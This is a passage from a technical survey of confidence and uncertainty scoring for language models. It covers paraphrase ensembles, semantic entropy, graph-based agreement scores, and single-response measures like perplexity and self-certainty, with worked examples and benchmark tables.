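| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 12 | 2 × 6 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| 12 | 3 × 4 | 0.864 | 0.708 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

On TriviaQA, sampling six wordings once each worked better than sampling one wording twelve times, and took about half the compute. The two options performed almost equally on Natural Questions, where all the gains were smaller. AUROC typically varied by about 0.01 between runs, so these figures don't show whether four wordings are better than six when there are twelve samples.

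The benefit of varying the wording also depended on the score. With six samples on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.756 to 0.803. On Natural Questions, the AUROC of ordinary entropy, which treats "USA" and "The United States" as different answers, stayed near 0.54 however the researchers divided the samples among wordings.

In a separate comparison, Cox and colleagues tested each question with six paraphrases, six sets of added tokens or six system prompts. All three changes improved AUROC without reducing accuracy, and paraphrasing helped most. Changing the temperature improved AUROC only when accuracy fell. Taking the answer shown to the user from a separate low-temperature run, as Cecere and colleagues did, would avoid most of that loss of accuracy.

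The variance also splits into two parts, one from repeats of the same wording and one from differences between wordings:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

Suppose answers lie on a line, with one answer at 0 and another at 1. Three samples from the first wording of the prompt are at 0, 0 and 0, and three from the second are at 1, 1 and 0. The variance is 0 within the first group and 0.22 within the second, for an average of 0.11. The group averages are 0 and 0.67, and the variance between them is also 0.11. The total variance is 0.22, and half of it comes from the wording.

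Cox and colleagues call the uncertainty within each wording aleatoric and the uncertainty between wordings epistemic. Those names fit loosely, because a model that guesses among the same three dates under every wording has no variance between wordings, but its uncertainty still comes from a lack of knowledge.

The effect of paraphrasing also differed between two versions of Llama 2 7B. The base version had only learned to predict text, while developers had trained the chat version further on human preferences. With twelve samples, moving from one wording to six changed the AUROC as follows:

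| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.875 to 0.881 | 0.778 to 0.779 |
| Chat | 0.792 to 0.836 | 0.681 to 0.731 |

The paper suggests that the additional training made the chat model more sensitive to wording. With two wordings sampled six times each, differences between wordings made up 38% of the chat model's variance on TriviaQA and 34% of the base model's. The paper estimates that this share would be about 17% even for a model unaffected by wording, because averages of six samples differ by chance. The gap between the two models is fairly small and nearly disappears with six wordings sampled twice each. Paraphrasing helped the base model little, but the chat model's scores with six wordings were still worse than the base model's with one.

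### Dividing a fixed budget

New wordings help for much the same reason that a pollster learns more from ten households than from ten people in one household. Suppose the model's chance of giving a particular answer varies between wordings with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and let $\sigma_w^2$ be the average variance between repeats of the same wording. If a developer uses $p$ wordings and $r$ repeats of each to estimate how often the model gives that answer, the squared standard error is

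$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{pr}$$

The budget fixes the total number of samples, $pr$, and therefore the second term. Only more wordings can reduce the first. Suppose the model gives the answer half the time on average, but the chance varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.09, $\sigma_w^2$ is 0.16, and the standard errors are:

| Wordings × repeats | Samples | Standard error |
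|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 12 | 0.32 |
| 6 × 1 | 6 | 0.20 |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 0.19 |
| 12 × 1 | 12 | 0.14 |

Even a million repeats of one wording would leave an error of 0.30. If the wording makes no difference, $\sigma_b^2$ is zero and every way of dividing the same budget between wordings and repeats does equally well, which is roughly what happened with the base version of Llama 2.

According to this formula, every sample should use a new wording. Cox and colleagues did not test twelve wordings sampled once each, so the recommendation has no direct evidence at that number of samples. The formula also treats all paraphrases as equally good, but the twelfth paraphrase of a short question may be awkward or slightly wrong.

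With about six samples, the best-supported choice is one response per wording. With twelve, three to six wordings with a few responses each worked well. Measuring how much the wording matters requires at least two responses per wording, because answers can vary even when the wording stays the same. It also makes sense to include the user's original request among the wordings and return the answer to that version, since it is the one the user wrote.

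Some newer evidence suggests that more paraphrases help. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a method that returns a set of possible answers meant to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, going from two to four to six paraphrases made the sets smaller and raised the share that contained the right answer.

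### Rewording instructions

These results come mainly from questions with one right answer. For instruction-following, Dong and colleagues built IFEval++, which adds nine related prompts to each of IFEval's 541. Three reword the original, three add a compatible requirement, and three change a requirement or the task. One original prompt asks for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. One new version rewords it, another also asks for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs, and a third changes the length to around 450 words. A model gets credit for a group only if its responses to all ten prompts pass, though the added compatible requirements don't count towards the grade.

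GPT-5 did best of the 46 models tested, and Llama 3.3 70B did best among those with downloadable weights. The table gives the percentage of groups in which every response passed:

| Prompts that must all pass | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9 | 92.1 |
| Original and three rewordings | 90.4 | 88.9 |
| Original and three with an added requirement | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Original and three with a changed requirement or task | 88.7 | 80.6 |
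| All ten | 78.4 | 71.0 |

Rewordings alone lowered Llama's score by only 3.2 points and GPT-5's by 5.5, so the fall from 92.1 to 71.0 does not show that rewording often stops a model from complying. The other six prompts in each group are requests for something different and would not belong in a prompt-based ensemble.

Dong and colleagues also ran Llama ten times on each original prompt at temperature 1, and all ten responses passed for 85.6% of prompts. The ten related prompts therefore exposed failures that repeating the original prompt did not. It is unclear how much of the difference came from wording, because most of the related prompts also changed the requirements.

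Models followed some requirements much less reliably than others. Across six of the stronger models, average compliance with a request for a title was 99.1%, and all ten responses complied in 96.0% of groups. For a request to write entirely in capital letters, the figures were 79.7% and 38.7%.

IFEval++ measures reliability and does not provide a confidence score. It uses a program to check which responses pass, while a confidence score has to predict this without the check. It also does not measure agreement between responses.

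In the benchmark, rewording a prompt sometimes turns a pass into a failure, so agreement across reworded prompts might help predict compliance, but Dong and colleagues did not test this. They tested other ways to predict, before generating a response, whether two small Qwen models would follow a prompt. Asking the model for its confidence and measuring the perplexity of the prompt both gave AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.76.

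### Averaging confidence across wordings

A score computed from a single response can also depend on the prompt's wording. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring this dependence by the standard deviation of a confidence score across equivalent prompts that produce equivalent answers. If the score moves from 0.9 to 0.6 while the answer stays the same, the difference reflects the wording, and averaging the score over several wordings should reduce this effect.

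Zollo and Zemel varied the prompts given to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for a robot. The models in the study represent those commands as tokens, and the baseline confidence is the average probability of the tokens chosen for the first action. Zollo and Zemel computed this confidence for 20 rewordings of each instruction and took the mean. The robot always followed the original instruction, so the rewordings affected only the estimate of whether it would succeed.

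They tested the method in simulation, with 500 trials for each set of tasks:

| Model | Tasks | ECE, original wording | ECE, average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.060 | 0.036 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 |
| NORA | Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 |
| MolmoAct | Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 |

ECE fell by 24% to 40% for OpenVLA and barely changed for the other three models. Even for OpenVLA, the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), improved by only 3% to 4%. Averaging therefore brought confidence closer to the overall success rate but did little to improve how well it separated successful trials from failures.

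The OpenVLA results held when the researchers used two other sets of instructions to generate the rewordings. ECE generally fell as they increased the number of rewordings from 1 to 5, 10 and 20, well beyond the point where SPUQ levelled off. The extra rewordings require relatively little computation because the model predicts only one action for each, rather than repeating the whole task.

This approach also avoids having to decide whether two responses agree. Depending on the set of tasks, only 10% to 43% of the rewordings of OpenVLA's instructions produced exactly the same first movement as the original wording. But the average difference in each direction of movement was at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. An exact-match rule would have counted most of the rewordings as disagreeing with the original.

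## Turning a set of responses into one score

A developer can reduce a set of responses to one score in two basic ways. One is to compute a probability for each run and average the probabilities, as Zollo and Zemel did for robot commands. The other is to measure how much the responses agree. For the same set of runs, one method can give a high score and the other a low one.

### One ensemble, conflicting scores

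Gao and colleagues illustrate SPUQ with the question of whether the rapper Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Jay-Z is 17 years older, so the answer is yes. GPT-3 answered "No" with a probability of 92%, then changed its answer for two of four paraphrases:

| Wording | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 92% |
| Asks whether it is likely | Yes | 83% |
| Replaces "reach" with "hit" | No | 97% |
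| Mentions Lamar first | Yes | 94% |
| Asks whether it is possible | No | 95% |

Let $y_0$ be the original answer and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ the answers to the $k$ altered prompts. SPUQ usually scores $y_0$ by its weighted average similarity $s$ to the others:

$$c_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for the other one. With equal weights, the score is $(0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.50$. SPUQ also has a version that computes a confidence $c_i$ for each response separately, such as its probability, and averages them:

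$$c_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k} c_i$$

The average is 92.2% because GPT-3 assigned a high probability to its answer every time, even when it contradicted an earlier one. This average mixes the probability of "Yes" under some wordings with the probability of "No" under others, so it does not measure support for either answer.

Averaging the probability of one fixed answer solves this problem. If the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 100%, then "No" has probabilities of 92%, 17%, 97%, 6% and 95% under the five wordings, with a mean of 61.4%. The standard deviation is 41 percentage points for "No", compared with 5 for whichever answer GPT-3 gave. These figures don't show that "No" is wrong, and it still has more support than "Yes". But a company that sends answers to an employee when confidence is below 80% would send this one if it used the agreement score or the mean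 for "No", and wouldn't if it used the mean for whichever answer GPT-3 gave.

SPUQ gives the most weight to prompts close to the original, but those prompts are also likely to reproduce any error in the original answer. For answers longer than a word or two, Gao and colleagues replaced exact matching with one of three measures of text similarity. In all five tuning rounds for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the best choice was ROUGE-L, which scores two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order.

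### Means and variances of probabilities

In their comparison on MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, Huang and colleagues computed two scores from repeated runs. Let $SP_n$ be the probability of the response on run $n$. The expectation and variance over $N$ runs are:

$$\text{Unt-Exp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} SP_n \qquad\qquad \text{Unt-Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} SP_n^2 - (\text{Unt-Exp})^2$$

The idea is that a good response should have a high expectation and a low variance. The formulas match those that Fomicheva and colleagues used for translation, except that $SP_n$ is the product of the token probabilities instead of their average logarithm, so it isn't adjusted for length.

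With a plain product, length can determine the variance almost entirely. Any variance equals the squared mean multiplied by the relative variance:

$$\text{Unt-Var} = (\text{Unt-Exp})^2 \times v$$

The factor $v$ measures how much the runs differ relative to their mean, which is what the score should capture. With ten runs, $v$ cannot exceed 9. The squared mean has a far wider range. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the squared mean is about $10^{-6}$ for a 30-token response and $10^{-58}$ for a 300-token one.

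The variance can therefore rank responses in the wrong order. Suppose two runs give nearly the same probabilities for a short response and very different ones for a long response:

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 30 | 300 |
| Average token probability (geometric mean) on each run | 0.799 and 0.801 | 0.70 and 0.90 |
| Variance of the plain product | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9 \times 10^{-29}$ |
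| Variance of the average log-probability | 0.000002 | 0.016 |

The plain product makes the long response look more stable by 19 orders of magnitude. The average log-probability correctly shows that it varied much more. Software that follows the printed formulas will have this problem, but taking logarithms and dividing by length mostly avoids it.

The mean has a related weakness. In the table, nearly all of the long response's mean comes from the run with the higher probability. If each run produces a new response, one unusually short response out of ten can determine both the mean and the variance, whatever the other nine contain.

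A score that depends on response length may still appear to work. When detecting faulty reasoning on three sets of maths problems, *TokUR* (2025) found that adjusting for length lowered the AUROC of both the response's log-probability and the paper's own score. Length alone, with shorter responses counted as more reliable, was competitive with the other methods. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) warns that automatic graders can also favour responses of a certain length, so a confidence score may agree with the grader only because both vary with length. A sensible check is whether a probability score predicts quality better than the number of tokens does.

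### Counting answers and comparing texts

Scores that compare responses don't need token probabilities, so they also work with closed models. For short answers, software can count how many runs returned each one. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) takes the share of the most frequent answer as a measure of confidence and entropy as a measure of spread. If $p_k$ is the share of runs that returned answer $k$, the entropy is

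$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when every run gives the same answer and rises as the runs spread over more answers. When there are only two different answers, a lower top share always means a higher entropy. With more answers, the two measures can differ, as in these invented sets of ten:

| Answers | Top share | Entropy | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of A, five of B | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
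| Five of A, five different others | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.70 |

The last column, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two answers drawn at random (with replacement) differ. Answer A has the same share in both sets, but in the second no other answer has a share close to A's.

Ngu, Lee and Shakarian (2023), in *Diversity Measures*, tested entropy and Gini impurity with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, maths word problems and joining the last letters of words. Failure rates rose with entropy, and at a temperature of 0.7 a straight line explained 81% to 97% of the variation. These figures overstate how well entropy identifies individual errors, because each point was an average over at least 100 questions and the groups overlapped, which smooths out most of the differences between questions.

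Counting fails when responses express the same answer in different words. The simplest alternative is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. It takes little compute but ignores word order and can give a high score to texts that differ by one crucial word. "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital" share four of five words, so their similarity is 0.8.

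Embeddings handle paraphrases better because they place texts with similar meanings close together. The distance or angle between two embeddings then measures how similar the responses are. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the expected similarity between two responses drawn independently from the same model.

Embeddings can be a poor way to measure agreement between numerical answers. Ngu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question many times under each of 20 prompts, and kept the answer from the prompt with the least varied responses. On the maths problems, measuring variation by entropy did better than 19 of the 20 individual prompts, but measuring it by distance from the centre of the embeddings gave a failure rate 18% higher than the average prompt's. The researchers suggest that answers such as 5 and −5 have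 similar embeddings even though at most one can be right.

A more precise option is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It can be much smaller than the language model under test because it only compares two answers, without determining which is right. *Generating with Confidence* used the classifier's probability of entailment (that one response implies the other) as the similarity. This worked better than checking that the responses did not contradict each other. When asked why the plague of Athens was so devastating, a model gave answers that included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". These don't contradict each other, so the contradiction-based score indicated low uncertainty about a set of mostly useless answers. The choice between entailment, contradiction and word overlap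 mattered more than the formula for combining the similarities.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to meanings instead of exact wordings. Software takes the responses one at a time and compares each with the groups formed so far. If the new response and an existing group imply each other, it joins that group. Otherwise, it starts a new one. If group $C_k$ holds a share $p(C_k)$ of the responses, then

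$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -\sum_k p(C_k) \ln p(C_k)$$

Suppose ten runs answer the question of where Victoria's parliament sits, with these invented counts:

| Response | Count | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 4 | Melbourne |
| It sits in Melbourne | 2 | Melbourne |
| Melbourne, Australia | 1 | Melbourne |
| Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 1 | Sydney |

Treating the five wordings as different answers gives an entropy of 1.47. Grouping them by meaning leaves shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

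$$H_{\text{semantic}} = -(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.80$$

Ten responses with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30.

This version uses counts. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the original version of semantic entropy weights each group by the sequence probabilities of its members, so it needs access to token probabilities. If the software multiplies these without adjusting for length, longer responses tend to get less weight here too. For example, a full sentence naming Melbourne, with a probability of 0.001, would get one hundredth of the weight of the single word "Canberra", with a probability of 0.1. Normalising the probabilities for length reduces this problem.

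The count version has a different weakness, which is that it ignores meanings that haven't appeared yet. *SENECA* (2026) notes that semantic entropy typically relies on only about ten responses, and *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) shows that counts tend to underestimate entropy at such sample sizes. If a model has 20 equally likely answers with different meanings, the true entropy is 3.00, but ten responses can't produce a figure above 2.30. The shortfall tends to be largest for requests with many possible answers, so the score understates the difference between a request with a few answers and one with dozens.

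Both papers propose corrections. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* estimates how many meanings exist, including those that have not appeared. *SENECA* estimates the total probability of the unseen meanings. In simulations with 72 distributions, it was more accurate than existing methods for small samples. A developer who only needs to rank answers may gain less from these corrections than one who needs an accurate entropy estimate.

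### Graphs and partial similarity

Meanings don't always fall into separate groups. *Generating with Confidence* gives the example of asking which city had Zeus as its patron god. "Olympia" and "Greece" are not the same answer, but they are closer than "Olympia" and "Corinth". An NLI classifier can also match A with B and B with C but not A with C, and then the groups depend on the order in which the software compares the responses.

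Graph-based scores avoid the need to group responses. They treat each of the $m$ responses as a point and connect every pair with a strength $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, the average of the similarities in the two directions. Let $W$ be the matrix of these strengths and $D$ a matrix with the row totals of $W$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The normalised graph Laplacian is

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} W D^{-1/2}$$

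where $I$ is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of this matrix describe how the points cluster, and they give a continuous version of the number of meanings:

$$U_{\text{EigV}} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Suppose two responses are "Olympia" and one is "Greece". If the similarity between "Olympia" and "Greece" is 0, the eigenvalues are 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 2. A similarity of 0.5 gives eigenvalues of 0, 0.7 and 1 and a score of 1.3. A similarity of 1 gives eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 1 and a score of 1. In the published examples, ten answers to a question about Pink Floyd scored slightly above 2, and ten answers about the death of Kathleen Ferrier scored almost 6.

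The row totals also give a confidence score for each response. The total for response $j$ divided by $m$ is its average similarity to the whole set, including itself. In the Zeus example, if the similarity between Olympia and Greece is 0.5, each Olympia response scores 0.83 and Greece scores 0.67. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes a similar score that excludes each response's similarity to itself. Another option, eccentricity, uses the eigenvectors of $L$ as coordinates and measures how far each response lies from the centre.

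*Generating with Confidence* compared these scores by rejecting the least certain questions first and averaging accuracy over all rejection rates. For the original LLaMA 13B on TriviaQA, this average was 85.3% with the row-total score, 79.2% with semantic entropy and 78.8% with the number of meaning groups, compared with 61.2% for random rejection and 87.0% for perfect rejection. For Llama 2, semantic entropy did slightly better than the row-total score, at 94.0% against 93.1%. Graph scores are therefore a good choice when token probabilities are unavailable, but their advantage over semantic entropy depends on the model.

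Kernel language entropy uses a diffusion equation to spread similarity through a graph, scales the resulting matrix so that its eigenvalues sum to one, and computes the entropy of those eigenvalues (*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, 2026). *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that semantic entropy, the Laplacian scores and the kernel score can all use the same table of entailment probabilities. Once a developer has computed that table for one score, the others take little extra computation, so the paper combines them all into a single score.

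### Variance between embeddings

The total embedding variance that Cox and colleagues used to compare paraphrases with repeats is the trace of the covariance matrix, meaning the sum of the variances along each dimension of the embedding. For embeddings $\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_m$ with average $\bar{\mathbf{e}}$, it equals

$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \bar{\mathbf{e}} \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert \mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_j \rVert^2$$

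The middle expression is the average squared distance from the centre. The right-hand expression is half the average squared distance between two responses, so this score also measures pairwise agreement.

The split into variance within and between wordings also works in several dimensions. Suppose one wording produces responses at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and another at (4, 0) and (4, 2). The variance is 4 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, for a total of 5. Within each wording, the responses differ only along the second dimension, which contributes 1. The remaining 4 comes from the gap between the wordings' averages, (0, 1) and (4, 1), so rewording the prompt accounts for 80% of the total variance. Researchers can split entropy in a similar way, but they first have to sort the responses into separate groups, which discards partial similarities.

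In their experiments, Cox and colleagues took the coordinates from the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian rather than from an ordinary embedding model. With the same coordinates and the same number of responses $m$, total variance ranks requests exactly as the request-level version of eccentricity does, because that version equals $\sqrt{m \times \text{variance}}$. The main advantage of the variance is that it is the sum of a part due to differences between wordings and a part due to differences between repeats of the same wording.

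### Including the similarity of the prompts

*Inv-Entropy* compares the prompts as well as the responses. It builds one table of similarities between the altered prompts and another between the responses to them, then divides each row by its total. Each row then gives the probabilities of moving from one item to another, with moves to similar items more likely. If $P_x$ is the resulting table for prompts and $P_y$ the one for responses, the product $P_y P_x$ describes a walk that moves from a response to a similar response, then from that response's prompt to a similar prompt.

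Let $q_i$ be the chance that a walk starting at response $i$ ends at the prompt that produced it. The score is

$$-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i$$

To account for random sampling, the researchers generate several responses to each prompt. They repeatedly choose one response per prompt at random, score each resulting set, and average the scores.

The score works only if the prompts differ in their similarity to one another. If the similarity measure rated five paraphrases as identical, every entry in $P_x$, and therefore every $q_i$, would be 1/5, and the score would be $\ln 5$ whatever the model answered. The paper's procedure creates more variety by deleting keywords or replacing them with synonyms or broader or narrower terms. Some of these changes could alter the task, which the method tries to offset by giving more weight to prompts with similar meanings and similar responses.

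### Confidence in a request or in a response

Semantic entropy, the number of meanings and total variance measure uncertainty about a request, not confidence in one response. In the invented Victoria example, the semantic entropy is 0.80 whether the user sees "Melbourne" or "Sydney".

A company can use a request-level score to decide which questions to send to a stronger model or an employee, but it needs a response-level score to decide whether a particular draft is good enough. *Generating with Confidence* found that response-level scores typically predicted the correctness of individual responses better than request-level scores did. Even three responses per question were enough for a useful score.

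A developer can compute a response-level score by measuring agreement with the answer the user will see, or by computing the probability of that answer under several conditions. *Beyond Glass-Box Features* (2021), a study of machine translation, treats similarity to the delivered translation and similarity among the sampled translations as separate measures. They can rank answers in opposite orders, as in these invented sets of five:

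| Answer the user sees | Other four answers | Agreement with that answer | Agreement among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | Melbourne four times | 0 | 0.6 |
| Melbourne | Melbourne twice, Canberra, Sydney | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In the first set, six of the ten possible pairs agree, but none of them includes the answer the user sees. A score based on agreement among all members would still give that answer higher confidence than the one delivered in the second set. This problem can arise when the delivered answer is generated at a different temperature or under a different prompt from the rest. The measures can also differ when the delivered response overlaps with every other response but the others have little in common. For example, a long list of the benefits of exercise may share one item with each of several short lists that do not overlap with one another.

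The alternative is to keep the delivered response and recompute its probability, as in the fixed-answer version of the Jay-Z example. Writing a 300-token response takes about 300 steps, because the model chooses each token only after the previous one. Once the text exists, the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in a single forward pass (one run through the network). Ten new responses of that length therefore take about 3,000 steps, while scoring one response under ten prompts takes ten passes. Each pass processes more text than a single step, but rescoring is still much faster.

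Fomicheva and colleagues rescored fixed translations in the same way, using dropout instead of new prompts. Rescoring requires token probabilities for a text that the developer supplies, so it does not work with models that return only text. Prompts that ask for different styles can also lower the probability of a good response for reasons unrelated to its quality.

When the possible answers form a fixed list, a developer can score every option this way. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* tests three ways to combine an option's probabilities across paraphrases: a plain average, an average that gives more weight to paraphrases close to the original, and the lowest value. In the Jay-Z example, the plain average is 61.4% for "No" and 38.6% for "Yes", but the lowest values are 6% and 3%. Using the lowest value guards against unstable answers,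 but it means one bad paraphrase can determine the score. The paper's probabilities come from a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. This classifier produced most of the improvement in answer-set size, while paraphrasing mainly made the results more stable when the wording changed.

Some methods use both probabilities and agreement. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) argues that scores computed only from sampled texts waste the information in the model's probabilities. Its method starts with an uncertainty score for the response and reduces it if the response resembles the sampled alternatives. This can separate two equally probable answers when only one agrees with other runs. It is less likely to catch an error like GPT-3's "No", which starts with low uncertainty because the model gave it a probability of 92%.

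## Confidence measures that need only one response

Most single-response measures cost almost nothing once the model has written its answer.

| Measure | What it uses | Access needed | Cost beyond the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Probability of each chosen token | Those probabilities | Almost none |
| Mean token entropy | Probabilities of all tokens at each position | The whole distribution | Almost none |
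| Variance within the response | Probability of each chosen token | Those probabilities | Almost none |
| Self-certainty | Probabilities of all tokens at each position | The whole distribution | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | Text only | A few tokens or a short extra request |
| P(True) | Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | Token probabilities for the reply | A short extra request |
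| Linear probe | Internal activations | The weights and labelled answers | Training, then almost none |

All of these measures except the probe are self-evaluation in the strict sense. The probe has to be trained on answers that someone has already marked as good or bad.

### Entropy and variance

Perplexity depends only on the tokens in the response and ignores the alternatives. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.5. The other half could belong to a single rival or be spread evenly over 50 tokens, and the perplexity is 2 either way. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second. Mean token entropy, which Huang and colleagues call Softmax-Ent, averages this quantity over the $N$ positions in a response. If $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$ and $V$ is the vocabulary, then

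$$\text{Softmax-Ent} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

Lower entropy means higher confidence. If a service reveals only the 20 most probable tokens, summing over those gives an approximation.

An average can hide one doubtful token among many easy ones. Suppose a model writes two five-token sentences, each naming a city:

| | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.95 four times, 0.20 for the city | 0.80 five times |
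| Mean probability | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0.09 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the log-probabilities | 0.39 | 0 |

In sentence A the phrasing was easy to predict, but the city was close to a guess. In sentence B the uncertainty is mild and even, as it might be when several phrasings would work equally well. The mean probability is the same for both, but the variance is higher for sentence A. One low probability sharply lowers the geometric mean, and therefore perplexity already reflects part of this difference. Variance thus adds less information to perplexity than to a plain mean.

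Fomicheva and colleagues proposed this idea for translation and used the standard deviation of the log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues adapted it as Softmax-Var. Writing $p_t$ for the probability of the chosen token, their formula is

$$\text{Softmax-Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} p_t\right)^2$$

In their text, however, Huang and colleagues describe the variance of log-probabilities, and the two versions can rank responses in opposite orders. If a 100-token response has 99 tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.001, its variance is 0.01 over probabilities and 0.47 over log-probabilities. If a response has half its tokens at 0.5 and half at 0.9, the variances are 0.04 and 0.09. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check which version their published code computes.

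The mean of the probabilities also limits their variance. If the mean is $m$, the variance can't exceed $m(1-m)$, which is 0.16 at a mean of 0.8 and under 0.05 at 0.95. A low variance may therefore only reflect a high average probability. A repetitive loop, for example, would have low entropy, variance and perplexity.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measured how far each distribution is from uniform, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. With $|V|$ tokens in the vocabulary, the score is

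$$\text{Self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{N|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{v \in V} \ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

A uniform distribution scores zero, and higher scores mean more confidence. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) prints an expanded version of the formula with the sign reversed, which would give the most confident responses the lowest scores.

Self-certainty and entropy can disagree, as in this example with a vocabulary of four tokens:

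| Probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.499, 0.499, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.71 | 2.42 |

The first distribution is more confident by entropy, which fits intuition, since the second splits its probability about evenly between two tokens. Self-certainty ranks the second as more confident because it weights every token equally. It therefore mainly reflects how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens, which make up nearly all of a real vocabulary.

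Kang and colleagues used self-certainty to choose among several responses from Llama 3.1 8B. On maths problems, the other scores they tested tended to rise with the length of the response, while self-certainty hardly changed. Perplexity also favoured responses that contained no usable answer, often because the text repeated itself or stopped early. Averaged over four sets of maths and code-reasoning problems, choosing by self-certainty gave an accuracy of 52.7%, compared with 47.9% for taking the first usable answer and 56.2% for a majority vote. Agreement therefore did better on these problems, where answers are short enough to count. Weighting the votes by self-certainty improved the majority vote's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

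The paper says that self-certainty generalises to open-ended tasks, where majority voting is impossible. Its only evidence is LiveCodeBench, a code-generation benchmark. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the advantage grew with the number of candidates. It also beat asking the model to pick the most consistent response. Programs are open-ended in that two correct ones can look quite different, but each still passes or fails its tests. The result is therefore little evidence about whether self-certainty can pick out the better response on tasks without such tests, such as writing a travel post.

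### Reasoning, difficulty and formatting

Scores based on token probabilities may mostly measure how fluent a response is, and a fluent response can be wrong. In *Reasoning or Fluency?*, Kim and Kim (2026) chose the best of ten responses by self-certainty, average log-probability or entropy, then chose again using scores computed with each reasoning step cut off from the steps before it. If the scores measured whether the steps followed from one another, the second choices should have been much less accurate. They report an average loss of less than one percentage point across their experiments, but some losses were larger. In one set of results for Qwen3-8B, accuracy stayed above 95% on a maths benchmark, where most candidates were probably right anyway, but fell from 52% to 45% on graduate-level science questions.

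Token probabilities also carry more information about the question than about the answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. Only one response to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question, so the score can't help choose between answers to the same question.

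They tested five reasoning models on competition maths and graduate-level science:

| Score | Right against wrong answers to one question | Easier against harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
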